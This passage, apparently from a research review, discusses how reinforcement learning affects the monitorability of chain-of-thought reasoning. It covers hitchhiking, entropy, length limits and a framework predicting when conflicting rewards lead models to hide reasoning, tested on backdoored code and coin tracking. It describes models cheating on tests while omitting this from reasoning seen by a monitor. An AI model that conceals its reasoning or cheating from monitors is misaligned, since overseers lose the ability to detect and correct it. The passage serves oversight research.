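Greater ability doesn't explain the gains, because the correlation between accuracy and monitorability varied from positive to negative, depending on the model and subject. Hitchhiking fits the dependence on training data better. A verifier for instruction following rewards close attention to the prompt, and the monitorability tests mostly add a hint to the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often. Consistent with this, models with higher monitorability directed more of their internal attention to the prompt, but their answers attended less to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that high scores could give a false sense of security, because the reasoning may mention the hint without determining the answer.

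They also find that monitorability usually rises as entropy falls, with a correlation of about −0.82 on medical questions for the smaller model. Algorithmic bias could contribute to this, since clipping can lower entropy even when rewards are random. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, where the model had fewer successes to learn from. This difference doesn't show which mechanism is responsible, because hard problems also produce fewer GRPO updates, which would weaken every mechanism. Measuring monitorability during a run with coin-flip rewards would be a better test.

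Raising the limit on training responses from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy slightly but lowered average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with the finding that a given model is easier to monitor when it reasons for longer. A model trained with a higher limit may learn to ramble, so that its extra tokens contain less information useful to a monitor.

### Predicting the loss from the reward

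In 2026, researchers proposed a framework meant to predict, before training, whether monitorability will fall. It splits the reward into a part that depends only on the final output and a part that depends only on the text of the reasoning. The output reward determines what the model has to compute, and the text reward determines what it may write there.

The two rewards conflict if no high-scoring text can describe the computation the model needs. For example, a model may have to cheat to pass its tests while a monitor penalizes any mention of cheating. The rewards are orthogonal if some high-scoring text also describes the computation honestly. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal because the model can describe its cheating in capitals. The rewards are aligned if writing the high-scoring text also helps the model reach good outputs, as when a grader rewards sound steps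 in a proof.

The researchers tested these predictions on two tasks: hiding a backdoor in code and keeping track of a coin through a series of flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards. Conflicting rewards were also harder to optimize, which may explain why some earlier attempts to make models hide their reasoning failed.

A conflict in this sense actively pushes against monitorability, and an aligned reward actively pushes towards it. The framework has no separate classes for the other mechanisms. An orthogonal reward permits honest and readable reasoning but doesn't favour it over other text with the same score. Random drift, a bias in the update rule or hitchhiking can still determine which text becomes more likely.

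An answer-only verifier doesn't reward the text, so the output reward has nothing to conflict with. The framework would predict no loss of monitorability, which matches the overall trend in OpenAI's two runs. It still allows readability to decline, because stray tokens can surround an honest solution. Feedback spillover is harder for the framework to explain, because a penalty on the final output alone removed information from the chain of thought.

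The framework also assumes that the model does its important reasoning in the chain of thought and that this reasoning starts out transparent. On many of the puzzles that Yu and colleagues used, the model could find the answer without its written reasoning. In such cases, output reward doesn't force useful computation into the text, and monitorability can decline without any conflict.
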